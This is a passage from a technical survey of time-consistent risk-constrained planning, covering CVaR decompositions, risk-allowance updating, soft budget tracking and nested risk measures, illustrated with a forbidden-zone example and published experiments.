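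If the plan is to enter despite the sign, the adversary can put a weight of 10 on the sign and 0 on its absence. The risk level after the sign is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. CVaR at level 1 is the mean, which is 2 for entering, and the formula gives 0.1 × 10 × 2 = 2, as it should. The committed agent therefore minimises expected cost once it has seen the sign, and it enters because 2 is less than 4. The level rises to 1 because runs with a sign make up exactly a tenth of all runs, so the worst tenth can contain all of them.

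The new levels average to the old one, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so an agent that becomes less cautious after one piece of news must become more cautious after another. *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) likewise concludes that a decision-maker with a risk measure on the final outcome has to accept a risk profile that varies over time.

The correct level is not always obvious. A weight of 2 on the sign also gives a CVaR of 2 for entering, because the adversary can fill the rest of the tail with harmless runs from either branch. The level after the sign would then be only 0.2. At that level entering has a CVaR of 10 and the detour has 4, so the agent would take the detour. Only levels above 0.5 lead the agent to enter. A level can thus give the correct CVaR for a plan and still lead the agent to choose a different one. Pflug and Pichler caution that their risk measures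 for later stages depend on the problem and cannot be fixed in advance.

### The flaw in the risk-level algorithm

Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned the decomposition into a planning algorithm in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). It adds the current risk level y to the state and works back from the end of the episode. With costs, the equation is

V(s, y) = min over a of { c(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · V(s′, y·ξ(s′)) }

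Here c(s, a) is the immediate cost, and the weights ξ obey the same rules as before, with y in place of α. This approach is attractive because y always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover it with a grid, whereas cumulative costs may vary very widely. The algorithm also seemed to provide the best policy for every starting α in a single run. Other researchers adopted it widely, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

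*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that the dynamic programming decomposition of CVaR can return the wrong answer however fine the grid of risk levels. Its counterexample uses payoffs, so higher is better, and sets the CVaR level α to 0.5. The agent starts in one of two equally likely states. In state 1 it can take a safe payoff of 0 or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 otherwise. State 2 always pays 10.

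If the agent plays safe in state 1, every outcome in the worst half pays 0, so the CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of outcomes that lose 50 and another 30% that pay 10, so the CVaR is −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm returns 4.

The error comes from the order of moves. In the true problem, the agent commits to a plan and the adversary then chooses the weights that hurt it most. The algorithm lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has set the risk level. The agent gambles if the adversary puts heavy weight on state 1, which makes the level there high, and plays safe if the weight is lower. A real agent has no adversary to respond to, so it has to choose one action in state 1. At the algorithm's solution, the level in state 1 is 0.6, where the two actions score the same. The algorithm can therefore select the gamble,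 which lowers the true CVaR to −14.

Pflug and Pichler's formula is still correct for measuring a fixed plan. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the mistake went unnoticed, since the algorithm works for evaluation and fails only when it is also used to choose actions. They prove that a similar decomposition works for value at risk. With payoffs, that formula maximises over risk levels and the agent also maximises, so the order of the two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

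### Whether the flaw can be repaired

A better algorithm could not produce a single policy that is optimal for every α. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves this with another small example. For starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the best plans take three different actions in the same state, yet the updated risk level there is 0.5 each time. A policy that depends only on the state and the risk level cannot take all three actions. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each target level.

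The threshold method avoids this difficulty because a policy that depends on z can serve every α. Only the starting value of z depends on α. Muni and colleagues use this to find solutions for all risk levels in one run.

Other recent methods also work around the flaw. Muni and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Kim and Min that learns both the value and the probability of the tail, but works only for fixed-length episodes. *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation* (2025) uses the whole distribution of accumulated reward. None of these methods restores the risk level as a sufficient summary of the past. For an agent that has to plan its own actions, the threshold is currently safer to carry forward than the risk level.

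### Planning over a prior on models

In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes applied static CVaR to agents that learn during the episode. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments, updates it as it acts, and tries to maximize the CVaR of its total return. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that splits one budget between making bad environments more probable in the prior and making bad luck more probable within each environment.

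Their planner treats the problem as a game against this adversary. It simulates many possible futures, concentrating on the most promising moves for each side, and uses a statistical model to choose which reweightings the adversary tries next. The agent runs 100,000 simulations before its first move and 25,000 before each later one. It replans at every step, but it starts from the updated risk level instead of the original α, so the objective is still the CVaR of the whole episode.

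The planner was tested on two tasks. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet up to 10. It does not know the probability of winning, which its prior puts at 10/11 on average. In the other task, a car chooses a route along four types of road whose travel times it has to learn. The table gives average returns over 2,000 episodes, where higher is better.

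| Task and objective | CVaR, α = 0.03 | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting, CVaR at 0.03 | 9.98 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Betting, CVaR at 0.2 | 0.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Betting, expected value | 0.00 | 17.07 | 59.36 |
| Driving, CVaR at 0.03 | 23.51 | 25.41 | 29.56 |
| Driving, CVaR at 0.2 | 18.91 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Driving, expected value | 5.56 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At α = 0.03 the betting agent hardly bets, giving up most of the possible winnings to avoid going broke. The improvement at α = 0.2 is much smaller, about 3 units with a standard error of about 1 on each figure. In the driving task the CVaR planner is clearly better at both levels, although its mean return is lower.

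Another result shows why the agent needs the full prior. A planner that used only the average probability of winning got a CVaR of 0 in the betting game at α = 0.03. If every bet had a 10/11 chance of success, six losses in a row would happen less than once in a million games. Under the actual prior, they happen in nearly 2% of games, because the agent may be facing a game it almost always loses. A fixed but unknown constraint has the same effect, since violations tend to occur together.

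Hau and colleagues point out that this work extended the flawed 2015 decomposition to the Bayesian setting without a proof. The returns in the table remain valid because they measure what the agents achieved. The claim that the planner was close to optimal in the betting game is weaker, because its benchmark was the 2015 algorithm, which scored 20.77 at α = 0.2 after more than two hours of computation. The new planner took about 79 seconds per episode, but it still scales poorly because it has to compute a posterior at every point in its search.

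Committing to the original CVaR objective can still leave a choice between policies. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the best CVaR and proposes choosing the one with the highest expected value. This does not worsen the original CVaR, and it stops a committed agent from being wasteful in runs that were never going to be among the worst.

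### Three agents on a ledge

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three ways to use CVaR over time. A fixed agent applies the same α to the remaining outcomes at every decision. A precommitted agent keeps the CVaR objective it chose at the start. A nested agent applies CVaR at each step to the risk value of the next step.

They first give an example with payoffs and α = 0.1. The agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a second choice, between 0 for certain and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, planning to gamble has a CVaR of 0.7 and planning to play safe has a CVaR of 0. At the second choice, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and playing safe still has a CVaR of 0. The fixed agent therefore plans to gamble but then takes the safe option. The precommitted agent's risk level rises from 0.1 to 1, as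 in the zone example, so it gambles as planned.

Their larger test is a grid with a lava pit along the bottom. The agent starts at the top left. It earns 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left and loses 15 for falling in. Any move may make it slip downwards, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At α = 0.18 the three agents behave quite differently:

- The precommitted agent heads right from every square, even beside the lava.
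- The fixed agent sets out to the right but turns back if it slips down.
- The nested agent gives up at the start and leaves on the left.

A precommitted agent would go left if it started on the bottom row with α = 0.18, but it goes right after slipping there from the top, "for the sake of its former self", as Gagne and Dayan put it. They report that going right gives a better CVaR from the start than turning back. They calculated the precommitted policy with a method based on the 2015 algorithm, so it may not be exactly optimal, but the smaller example is simple enough to check by hand.

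### Acting against a present attitude to risk

The main objection to precommitment is that the agent acts against its present attitude to risk, as it does when it turns right beside the lava. In the zone example, CVaR at α = 0.1 favours the detour once the sign has appeared. The committed agent enters the zone anyway, partly because of how it weighed runs without a sign, even though it already knows that this run has one. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) makes a related criticism, that static CVaR does not specifically address the danger a hidden state poses at each step.

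One can reply that α = 0.1 described only an attitude to whole runs. The designer never said how to treat the worst tenth of the runs with a sign, and the original objective already implies an answer. Bäuerle and Ott suggest treating the threshold u as the agent's measure of risk aversion, so that it minds only costs above u. On this reading, the committed agent has the same attitude before and after the sign, while the agent that replans lets its threshold jump from 0 to 4. Bäuerle and Ott call this an approximation, since the designer would be choosing u instead of α. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) extends the idea of consistent intermediate risk measures to a wider class of measures that includes CVaR.

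This is a better rationale for the later measures than Shapiro and Li's construction, which could justify entering even if the zone were almost certainly forbidden. The committed agent would take the detour if the sign raised the probability that the zone is forbidden above 0.4, because the expected cost of entering would then exceed 4.

The reply is harder to defend when the sign is common. Suppose the sign appeared in 30% of runs and still raised the probability of a forbidden zone to 0.2. Runs with a sign would then more than fill the worst tenth, and the risk level after the sign would be only one third. Entering would have a CVaR of 6, so the committed agent would take the detour. Two agents with the same beliefs about the zone in front of them would then act differently because one had considered the sign less likely.

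Keeping the original objective makes sense for a designer responsible for thousands of runs, because a rare branch contributes little to the total. It is much harder to justify to somebody inside the zone, who faces a 20% risk either way. The case for precommitment is therefore strongest when the designer cares about the whole distribution of runs, but it is hard to make when each decision has to be acceptable to the people it endangers.

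## The case for carrying forward the unspent risk allowance

An agent under a risk limit can commit to its original plan, or it can replan at any point as long as it also updates the limit. The original plan implicitly assigned a share of the total risk to every branch, so an agent that reaches a branch can solve the rest of the problem with that share as its new limit. On this view, the reversals come from applying a limit meant for the whole episode to one part of it.

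### Counting the slack already spent

Chong and colleagues use this idea to repair Haviv's example, where the best plan from state x stops being the best once the process reaches y. Let L be the original limit, p the probability of reaching y, and q the plan's average constraint cost if the process goes elsewhere. Their result implies that the limit at y should be

L_y = (L − (1 − p) · q) / p

In Haviv's example, the risk limit L is 0.125, and the half of all runs that never reach y use up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of it. That leaves 0.025 for y, and dividing by 0.5, the probability of reaching y, gives a limit of 0.05. The tempting action b, at 0.10, exceeds the new limit, so the agent keeps to its plan. Bellman's principle, that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal, holds once the limit accounts for the risk used on the other branch.

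The same formula can loosen a limit. In the lottery example, saving after a loss uses 0.18 of the permitted 0.3, which leaves 0.12 for a branch with probability 0.1. The limit after a win is therefore 0.12/0.1 = 1.2, which restricts nothing, so the winner may squander everything.

Chong and colleagues prove their result by penalizing each unit of constraint cost. They assume that at some fixed penalty the original plan is the best choice in every state it reaches, and that the penalty is zero if the plan leaves part of the limit unused. They then show that the same penalty works from every later state. The adjusted limit can therefore be understood more naturally as the agent applying the same penalty per unit of risk wherever it ends up.

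Such a price doesn't always exist. Suppose the total limit in the zone example were 0.01. Entering after the sign saves a detour worth 4 and has a violation probability of 0.2, so it breaks even at a price of 20 per violation. An agent that can randomize would enter half the times it sees the sign, which uses exactly 0.01. Without randomizing, it must take the detour and leave the allowance unused. The price would then have to be zero, but at that price the agent would rather enter.

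### The risk-to-go recursion

Chow and Pavone's *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2013) gives a method that needs no price. It adds the current allowance r, the risk-to-go, to the state x. For an agent with an uncertain constraint, x already includes both its position and its constraint posterior. At each step the planner chooses an action u and also a new allowance r′(x′) for every state x′ that might come next:

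V(x, r) = min over u and r′ of { c(x, u) + Σ P(x′ | x, u) · V′(x′, r′(x′)) }

subject to d(x, u) + ρ(r′(x′)) ≤ r

Here c is the ordinary cost the agent wants to minimise, d is the constraint cost, and V′ is the value function for the next stage. The one-step risk measure ρ combines the new allowances into a single number. If ρ is the expectation, the current constraint cost plus the average allowance passed to the next stage must not exceed the present allowance.

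Each new allowance must also be at least the lowest risk that any plan can achieve from x′. Chow and Pavone first compute these minimums by ordinary dynamic programming, and give any state with an allowance below its minimum a penalty large enough to rule it out. The planner then works backwards from the end of the episode.

The proof that this recursion finds the best plan has two parts. First, the optimal plan from (x, r) leaves some remaining risk in each possible next state. Those risks are a valid set of allowances, so the recursion can do at least as well as the optimal plan. Second, the action and allowances that the recursion selects can be joined to the best plan for each next state. Because ρ never falls when its inputs rise, the joined plan stays within r, so the recursion cannot do better than the best permitted plan.

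This also explains why replanning agrees with the original plan. An agent that arrives at x′ and solves the problem again with the allowance r′(x′) is solving a problem whose answer the first calculation already contained. Chow and Pavone prove this formally in their 2015 paper, and there they also give an explicit rule for updating the allowance:

r′(x′) = r + R(x′) − R(x)

R(x) is the risk of the rest of the optimal plan, measured from x. If R(x) rises, the allowance rises by the same amount, so any initial slack stays constant. This risk-to-go is called "conceptual" because the planner needs the optimal plan before it can use the rule.

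In the lottery example, the best permitted plan has a bankruptcy probability of 0.28, which leaves slack of 0.02. The rule gives an allowance of 1.02 after a win and 0.22 after a loss. The recursion therefore restores consistency by keeping the plan to squander, without making that plan more sensible.

The method covers any limit that planners can compute one step at a time, such as a chance constraint, with the expectation as ρ and the violation probability as d. It does not cover a static CVaR limit on the total cost, because the agent would need to carry a cost threshold forward instead.

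### At the sign

In the zone example with a total limit of 0.05, no violation can happen before the agent reaches the place where the sign may stand. The allowances only have to satisfy

0.1 · r(sign) + 0.9 · r(no sign) ≤ 0.05

The branch without the sign needs no risk allowance, which leaves up to 0.5 for the branch with the sign. Entering there needs only 0.2, so the agent enters as planned.

Carrying the allowance forward looks wrong to someone standing at the sign. The sign makes the zone ten times as likely to be forbidden, yet the agent's allowance can also rise tenfold. The agent's designer may have advertised a violation probability of at most one in twenty, but the person at the sign faces one in five. The average is brought down by safe runs in which no sign appears, and those runs don't help anyone at the sign.

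The reply is that the designer limited the share of runs that end in a violation, and the agent respects that limit. In 1,000 runs, about 100 have a sign, and entering in all of them produces about 20 violations, when the limit permits 50. The allowance at a sign is 0.5 only because the other 900 runs use none of the total, and the designer did not choose that figure as the right level of caution near signs. If 20 violations are too many to accept to avoid 100 detours, the designer should lower the total limit. Below 0.02, the allowance at a sign falls below 0.2 and the agent must take the detour. Carrying the allowance forward also makes agents stricter when other branches have used most of it, as in Haviv's example.

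This is sound accounting, but it assumes the designer knew how the planner would distribute the 0.05. A designer who writes "at most 5%" may well be imagining 5% on each occasion.

Chong and colleagues were dissatisfied with their own repair for a similar reason. They cite Alexander Shapiro's requirement that decisions should not depend on scenarios the agent already knows cannot happen, but the adjusted limit at y depends on one. Haviv proposed making the limit hold on every run, but no plan can do that in his example because half the runs end up in the region with 20% bad visits. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences that the agent's decision can still affect. At y, this means separate limits for the regions that a and b lead to, and the agent picks b. This solution gives up the single limit on the whole episode that the designer asked for.

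### The allowance as a martingale

A martingale is a random quantity whose expected future value always equals its present value. The violation probability of a fixed plan is a martingale as evidence arrives. In the zone example, it moves from 0.02 to either 0.2 or 0.

Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, turn this fact into a planning method for systems that move continuously under random disturbances, such as a robot among obstacles. They replace the chance constraint with an allowance q that must meet these conditions:

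- q starts at the original limit and is a martingale;
- q always stays between 0 and 1;
- q equals 1 at the end of every run that fails.

Any controller with such a q meets the original limit. The average final value of q equals the limit, and q is 1 in every failed run, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed the limit. Conversely, every controller that meets the limit has such a q. It is the conditional probability of failure plus the slack unused at the start, with the total frozen if it reaches 1. With a limit of 0.05 in the zone example, q starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.23 with the sign or falls to 0.03 without it. Chow and Pavone's explicit rule gives the same allowances.

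The controller now chooses at every moment how to steer and how strongly the allowance q should respond to each random disturbance. It can let q rise after one kind of disturbance only if q falls after the opposite kind. This is a smaller choice than in Chow and Pavone's recursion, which Huynh and colleagues criticise because in a continuous world the planner has to choose an entire function r′ at each step.

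The enlarged state (x, q) also shows when the limit matters. If q equals the lowest failure probability achievable from x, the agent has to follow the safest available course. If q is at least the failure probability of the plan it would choose without a limit, it can follow that plan. At the sign, an agent without a limit would enter and face a violation probability of 0.2. The allowance of 0.23 is higher, so the limit does not affect the decision.

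Huynh and colleagues say that a controller should require more safety when disturbances push it among obstacles, and less in open space. That aim is sensible, but their construction tends to do the opposite, because the conditional probability of failure is higher among obstacles and the risk allowance rises with it.

Their algorithm approximates the continuous problem by sampling points in the enlarged state space and solving a series of increasingly detailed MDPs. They prove that its solutions approach the best permitted solution as the number of samples grows. They assume that the controller can always observe the full state, so an agent with an unknown constraint would have to include its posterior in x before using the method.

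### What the state has to contain

Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, attribute the inconsistency to a badly chosen state. They take a standard control problem, which is time consistent, and add a limit on an expected value at the end. Chance constraints are limits of this kind. If the planner keeps the same numerical limit at each restart, a choice they call naive, the original plan may no longer be optimal, because the current state alone is not enough to determine whether the whole plan meets the limit.

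Their solution is to add the probability distribution of the state that the original plan predicts for the present moment. The planner then chooses an action for every state the system might be in, weighted by how probable each was, and applies the limit to the resulting distribution at the end. In the zone example, the agent at the sign would still take into account that 90% of runs have no sign. It would choose actions for both branches together and find that entering in both keeps the total at 0.02.

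The agent thus replans for states it knows it is not in. This is an odd way to use an observation, but it makes the dependence on other branches explicit, whereas the risk-to-go summarizes it in one number. Carpentier and colleagues acknowledge that their equation cannot be solved in practice when the state is continuous, because a distribution over continuous states has infinitely many dimensions.

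*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) limits risk over a whole mission by requiring the probability that the system stays safe at every step to be above some level. Separate limits for each step are easier to handle but give much weaker protection. For example, a 1% limit at each of 50 steps allows up to a 50% chance of at least one violation during the mission.

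Wang and Gros first try to replace the limit with a penalty that depends on the probability of a safe mission. Ordinary dynamic programming works if averaging the penalty over the next states gives the same result as applying the penalty to the averaged probability. Straight-line penalties have this property, but a hard limit does not, because it behaves like a penalty that jumps from zero to infinity. They show that an exact solution still exists if the planner adds a function to the state, though this makes the computation far more demanding.

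Carpentier and colleagues describe a simpler method for part of this problem. They add a yes-or-no variable that records whether a violation has happened yet. The probability of any violation during the mission is then the expected value of that variable at the end, which the risk-to-go recursion can handle. The difficulty with continuous states remains, but it now lies in choosing r′ rather than in the state.

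An agent that is unsure of the constraint may never find out whether it has violated it, so it needs a joint belief about the constraint and whether a violation has already occurred. For example, an agent might enter the same zone ten times when the zone has a 0.02 probability of being forbidden. Without the joint belief, it would count 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 against a limit of 0.05, although the probability of any violation is only 0.02. With the joint belief, the first entry uses 0.02 of the allowance and the other nine use none.

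### Predictive control that keeps the starting conditions

Engineers often avoid solving the whole problem in advance. In model predictive control, a controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action, measures the state and plans again. If it reapplies a chance constraint from each measured state, an unlucky disturbance can leave it with no plan that satisfies the constraint.

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) avoids this by keeping two versions of the state. The nominal state follows the controller's earlier predictions and excludes disturbances, and the constraints apply only to that state, with a margin for error. The measured state affects only the cost the controller minimises. The difference between the two states has the same distribution during execution as predicted at the start. The chance constraints therefore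 hold as judged from the initial state, and if the first problem has a solution, every later one does too.

The controller can thus use new measurements to choose a better plan among the permitted ones, but not to change which plans are permitted. This protects the original guarantee, but the controller ignores a warning unless it also affects the objective. The 2018 paper partly remedies this by adding a penalty for approaching the constraint as measured. The penalty helps when the model is wrong, and the theoretical guarantees still hold.

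*LQG for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) extends the method to systems whose state the controller can only estimate, using a Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise. This makes the controller more like an agent that plans from beliefs, although the uncertainty is about the system's state and the constraint is known. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) relaxes the rule about starting conditions. Its guarantee holds from the most recent measured state at which the planning problem had a solution, so the guarantee's starting point can move forward during the episode.

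Wang and Gros wrote in 2022 that they knew of no predictive controller that rigorously guaranteed a limit on the whole mission.

### Soft budget tracking

Two papers from 2026 carry some kind of budget through an episode while learning a policy, but they limit different quantities.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data and limits its expected total cost, with later costs discounted. Subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a budget of 2 remains and the next state has an unavoidable future cost of either 4 or 0, with equal probability. The expected cost is 2, so the plan is acceptable, but an agent that reaches the worse state with a budget of 2 has no permitted action.

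Soft budget tracking updates the budget δ as follows:

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a)) / γ

The agent may take action a in state s only if Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost achievable after taking that action, is at most δ. Each next state s′ then receives a budget of V*(s′), the lowest expected future cost achievable from that state, plus whatever was left over. If the discount factor γ is close to 1, the two states in the example receive budgets of 4 and 0.

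Brahmanage and Kumar prove that an agent following these rules always has a permitted action and that its expected discounted cost stays within the original limit. They acknowledge that the rules may exclude some policies that would also meet the limit.

The zone example is one such case. Apart from discounting, their update has the same form as Chow and Pavone's explicit rule, except that it uses the risk of the safest plan instead of the optimal one. The detour is always available, so the safest plan has zero risk with or without the sign, and the budget stays at about 0.05. Entering after the sign would mean 0.2 expected violations, more than the budget allows, so the agent refuses.

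| Way of dividing a total of 0.05 | Allowance with the sign | Allowance without it | Enter after the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible to the sign branch | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Explicit rule of Chow and Pavone | 0.23 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Soft budget tracking, γ close to 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |

In all three rows the allowances average 0.05, so each division stays within the total. Carrying an allowance forward does not by itself determine what the agent does at the sign. A designer who dislikes the first two rows could adopt the third and still have a valid limit on the whole episode, but the agent would make a detour that the limit doesn't require.

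Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 standard simulated tasks, including robot movement and driving. Its average cost was within the limit on every task. CAPS, an earlier method, also kept its average cost within the limit in each of the three groups of tasks, but exceeded it on four individual tasks. The two methods earned similar rewards in two of the groups, but in the driving group the new method scored 0.69 on a normalised scale and CAPS scored 0.38.

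Some episodes can exceed the limit even when the average cost is below it. On one navigation task, the average cost was 0.79 of the limit, but the standard deviation was 2.10, so some episodes must have gone well over.

### Limiting the probability itself

Lu and Yi address that problem with their chance constraint on the total discounted cost. They track the remaining budget alongside the state. This budget is an example of what they call a trajectory parameter, a summary of the past that a policy may depend on.

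For a given policy, they build a table of conditional violation probabilities, with an entry for every combination of state s, remaining budget b and time h. Each entry is the average of the entries that may follow:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b′, h + 1)

Here b′ is the budget left after action a. At the end, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, they round the initial budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only overstate a policy's risk.

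The agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it estimates them from samples and puts a confidence region around each estimate. It then fills in the table using the worst probabilities in those regions. The same regions apply to every policy, so the agent doesn't need new samples to check each one. With high probability, any policy that passes the check satisfies the original chance constraint, even if it was chosen after looking at the data. Lu and Yi also prove that their method needs close to the minimum possible number of samples. They assume a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem, but don't claim that it can do so quickly.

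Lu and Yi assume the agent knows the cost function, while Brahmanage and Kumar's agent learns about costs from data that record the cost of each step. Neither method updates a posterior over the constraints during the episode. An agent that is still learning the rules would have to include its posterior in the state and model the sign as a random transition.

Lu and Yi's agent carries forward a cost budget, but the permitted probability δ applies only at the start. Their table would show a violation probability of 0.2 for entering after the sign, but the plan would still pass the check, which uses only the initial figure of 0.02.

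## The case for nested risk measures

An agent that carries its unspent allowance forward is consistent, but it may still enter a zone with a one-in-five chance of being forbidden. Supporters of nested risk measures reject the initial judgement that this plan is acceptable. They hold that if one plan is safer than another in every situation that may arise tomorrow, the agent should judge it safer today.

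Static CVaR breaks this rule in the zone example. At the start, with α = 0.1, it ranks the plan to enter despite a sign as safer than the plan to detour, although the detour is safer once a sign appears and the two plans are identical if none does. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) notes that many theorists regard such reversals as irrational, and that the reversals also rule out ordinary dynamic programming.

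A nested measure removes the conflict by computing today's risk from tomorrow's. If the sign appears, the risk is 10 for entering and 4 for taking the detour. If it does not appear, the risk is 0. Applying CVaR again to these numbers gives 10 for the plan to enter and 4 for the plan to detour, so the agent plans the detour at the start and takes it when the sign appears.

### Composing one-step measures

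Andrzej Ruszczyński set out the standard construction in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). Its building block is a one-step conditional risk measure, ρ_t, which takes a cost the agent will know at time t + 1 and returns a number for each situation the agent could be in at time t. *Risk-Averse Optimal Paths*, by Ruszczyński and Çavuş, lists the usual requirements, which are the four conditions for coherence applied within each situation. CVaR meets them, as does the mean plus a fraction of the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean.

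The nested risk of a stream of costs c₀, c₁, …, c_T is then

c₀ + ρ₀( c₁ + ρ₁( c₂ + … + ρ_{T−1}(c_T) … ) )

A nested risk measure is time consistent because each ρ_t is monotone, meaning that it never rises when its input falls. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to time t, and from then on the first is no riskier in any situation. By monotonicity, the first plan is also no riskier when assessed at time t − 1, at t − 2, and so on back to the start.

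Ruszczyński also proved a converse, which *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) restates. Any time-consistent measure has this nested form under two mild conditions: a known present cost simply adds to the risk, and a stream of zero costs has zero risk. Anyone who accepts the opening principle and these conditions must therefore accept nesting. This is compatible with the theorem that only the expectation and the maximum break down into conditional versions of themselves, because a nested CVaR is not the CVaR of the total cost.

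The recursion also gives a Bellman equation:

V_t(s) = min over a of ρ_t( c + V_{t+1}(s′) )

For this to work, ρ_t must depend on the past only through the current state. Ruszczyński calls measures with this property Markov risk measures and derived versions of the standard value iteration and policy iteration algorithms for them. Fan and Ruszczyński later developed the theory for controlled processes more generally in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014).

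Coache and Jaimungal solve such equations with two neural networks, one for the policy and one for its nested risk. At every state the agent visits, their method simulates a further batch of possible next steps to estimate ρ_t. They acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation.

### Rectangular sets of probabilities

Every coherent risk measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. Economists who study decisions under several priors encountered the consistency problem in this form, and Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider addressed it with a condition called rectangularity.

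Iancu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that amounts to two tosses of a coin. The coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent pays 100 if the two tosses differ. After the first toss, the worst case is a coin that favours the opposite side, so the worst expected cost is 60 whether the toss was heads or tails. Before the first toss, either coin gives a probability of 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 that the tosses differ, so the worst expected cost is 48. The agent would therefore turn down a certain cost of 50 at the start, but prefer it after the first toss, whatever the result.

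A set of distributions over two coin tosses is rectangular if it contains every combination of any member's probabilities for the first toss, any member's for the second toss after heads, and any member's for the second toss after tails. The original set has two distributions, and adding the missing combinations brings it to eight. The worst expected cost at the start is then 60, so the agent accepts the certain cost of 50.

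Six of those eight distributions describe a coin whose bias depends on the toss, or on how the first toss landed. An agent that knows the coin has one fixed bias is guarding against distributions it knows are impossible. The same is true of an agent with a fixed but unknown constraint.

The set behind static CVaR isn't rectangular either. At α = 0.1, the adversary may make any outcome up to ten times as probable. In the zone example, it can raise the probability of a sign from 0.1 to 1, or raise the probability that the zone is forbidden, given a sign, from 0.2 to 1. It can't do both, because a forbidden zone starts with a total probability of 0.02 and can only reach 0.2. A rectangular set has to allow both. The agent then treats entering despite the sign as a certain violation, which gives the nested value of 10.

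### Adding the posterior

An agent with an unknown constraint needs its posterior in the state. Lin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, give the corresponding Bellman equation, with μ for the posterior and θ for the unknown parameter:

V_t(s, μ) = min over a of ρ_μ( E_θ[ c + V_{t+1}(s′, μ′) ] )

The expectation E_θ averages over the world's randomness for one candidate θ. The risk measure ρ_μ then combines these averages across candidates, weighted by the posterior μ. The agent is therefore averse to risk about the parameter but neutral about the world's randomness. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates μ to μ′.

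This division matters in the zone example, again with α = 0.1. A plan to detour after a sign costs 4 if the zone is forbidden, because there is always a sign. If the zone is allowed, a sign appears with probability 4/49, so the plan costs 0.33 on average. The worst tenth of the prior consists of the 2% where the zone is forbidden and another 8% where it is allowed, so the plan's nested value is (0.02 × 4 + 0.08 × 0.33)/0.1, or 1.06. The plan to enter despite the sign has a higher nested value, 2.65, so the agent chooses the detour.

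A static version of the same criterion would also choose the detour, by 1.06 to 2, because needless detours in an allowed zone count for little once the agent averages them with all the runs that had no sign. The reversal occurs only for α between about 0.39 and 0.5, whereas with CVaR of the total cost it occurred for every α from 0.05 to 0.5. In this example, applying risk aversion to the constraint alone removes most of the inconsistency, even without nesting.

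### The betting and inventory experiments

Lin and colleagues tested their method on two problems with six rounds each. In the betting problem, a gambler stakes up to 5 per round, gains twice the stake on a win and loses the stake otherwise. The gambler doesn't know the probability of winning but has a record of ten past bets. In the inventory problem, a manager restocks a warehouse without knowing the average demand but has ten past observations of it. They repeated each test with 100 data sets. The table gives the mean cost, with the variance across data sets in brackets. Negative costs are winnings.

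| Method | Betting, 45% chance of winning | Betting, 55% chance | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.6 | −8.82 (9.92) | −17.83 (8.24) | 81.63 (5.15) |
| Nested worst case | −2.38 (7.02) | −4.25 (4.49) | 83.25 (3.46) |
| Single best estimate | −6.30 (26.46) | −17.95 (34.22) | 84.44 (54.17) |
| Robust plan with no updating | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 99.77 (0) |

The bet is worth taking if the chance of winning exceeds one third. When the true chance was 45%, the gambler who relied on a single estimate put the chance below one third in 40 of the 100 data sets and never bet in those cases. In the other 60, the results are consistent with staking the maximum every time, for expected winnings of 10.5. This split accounts for both the average of 6.30 and the large variance. The nested gambler was often just as cautious at first, but began to bet once later results raised its estimate.

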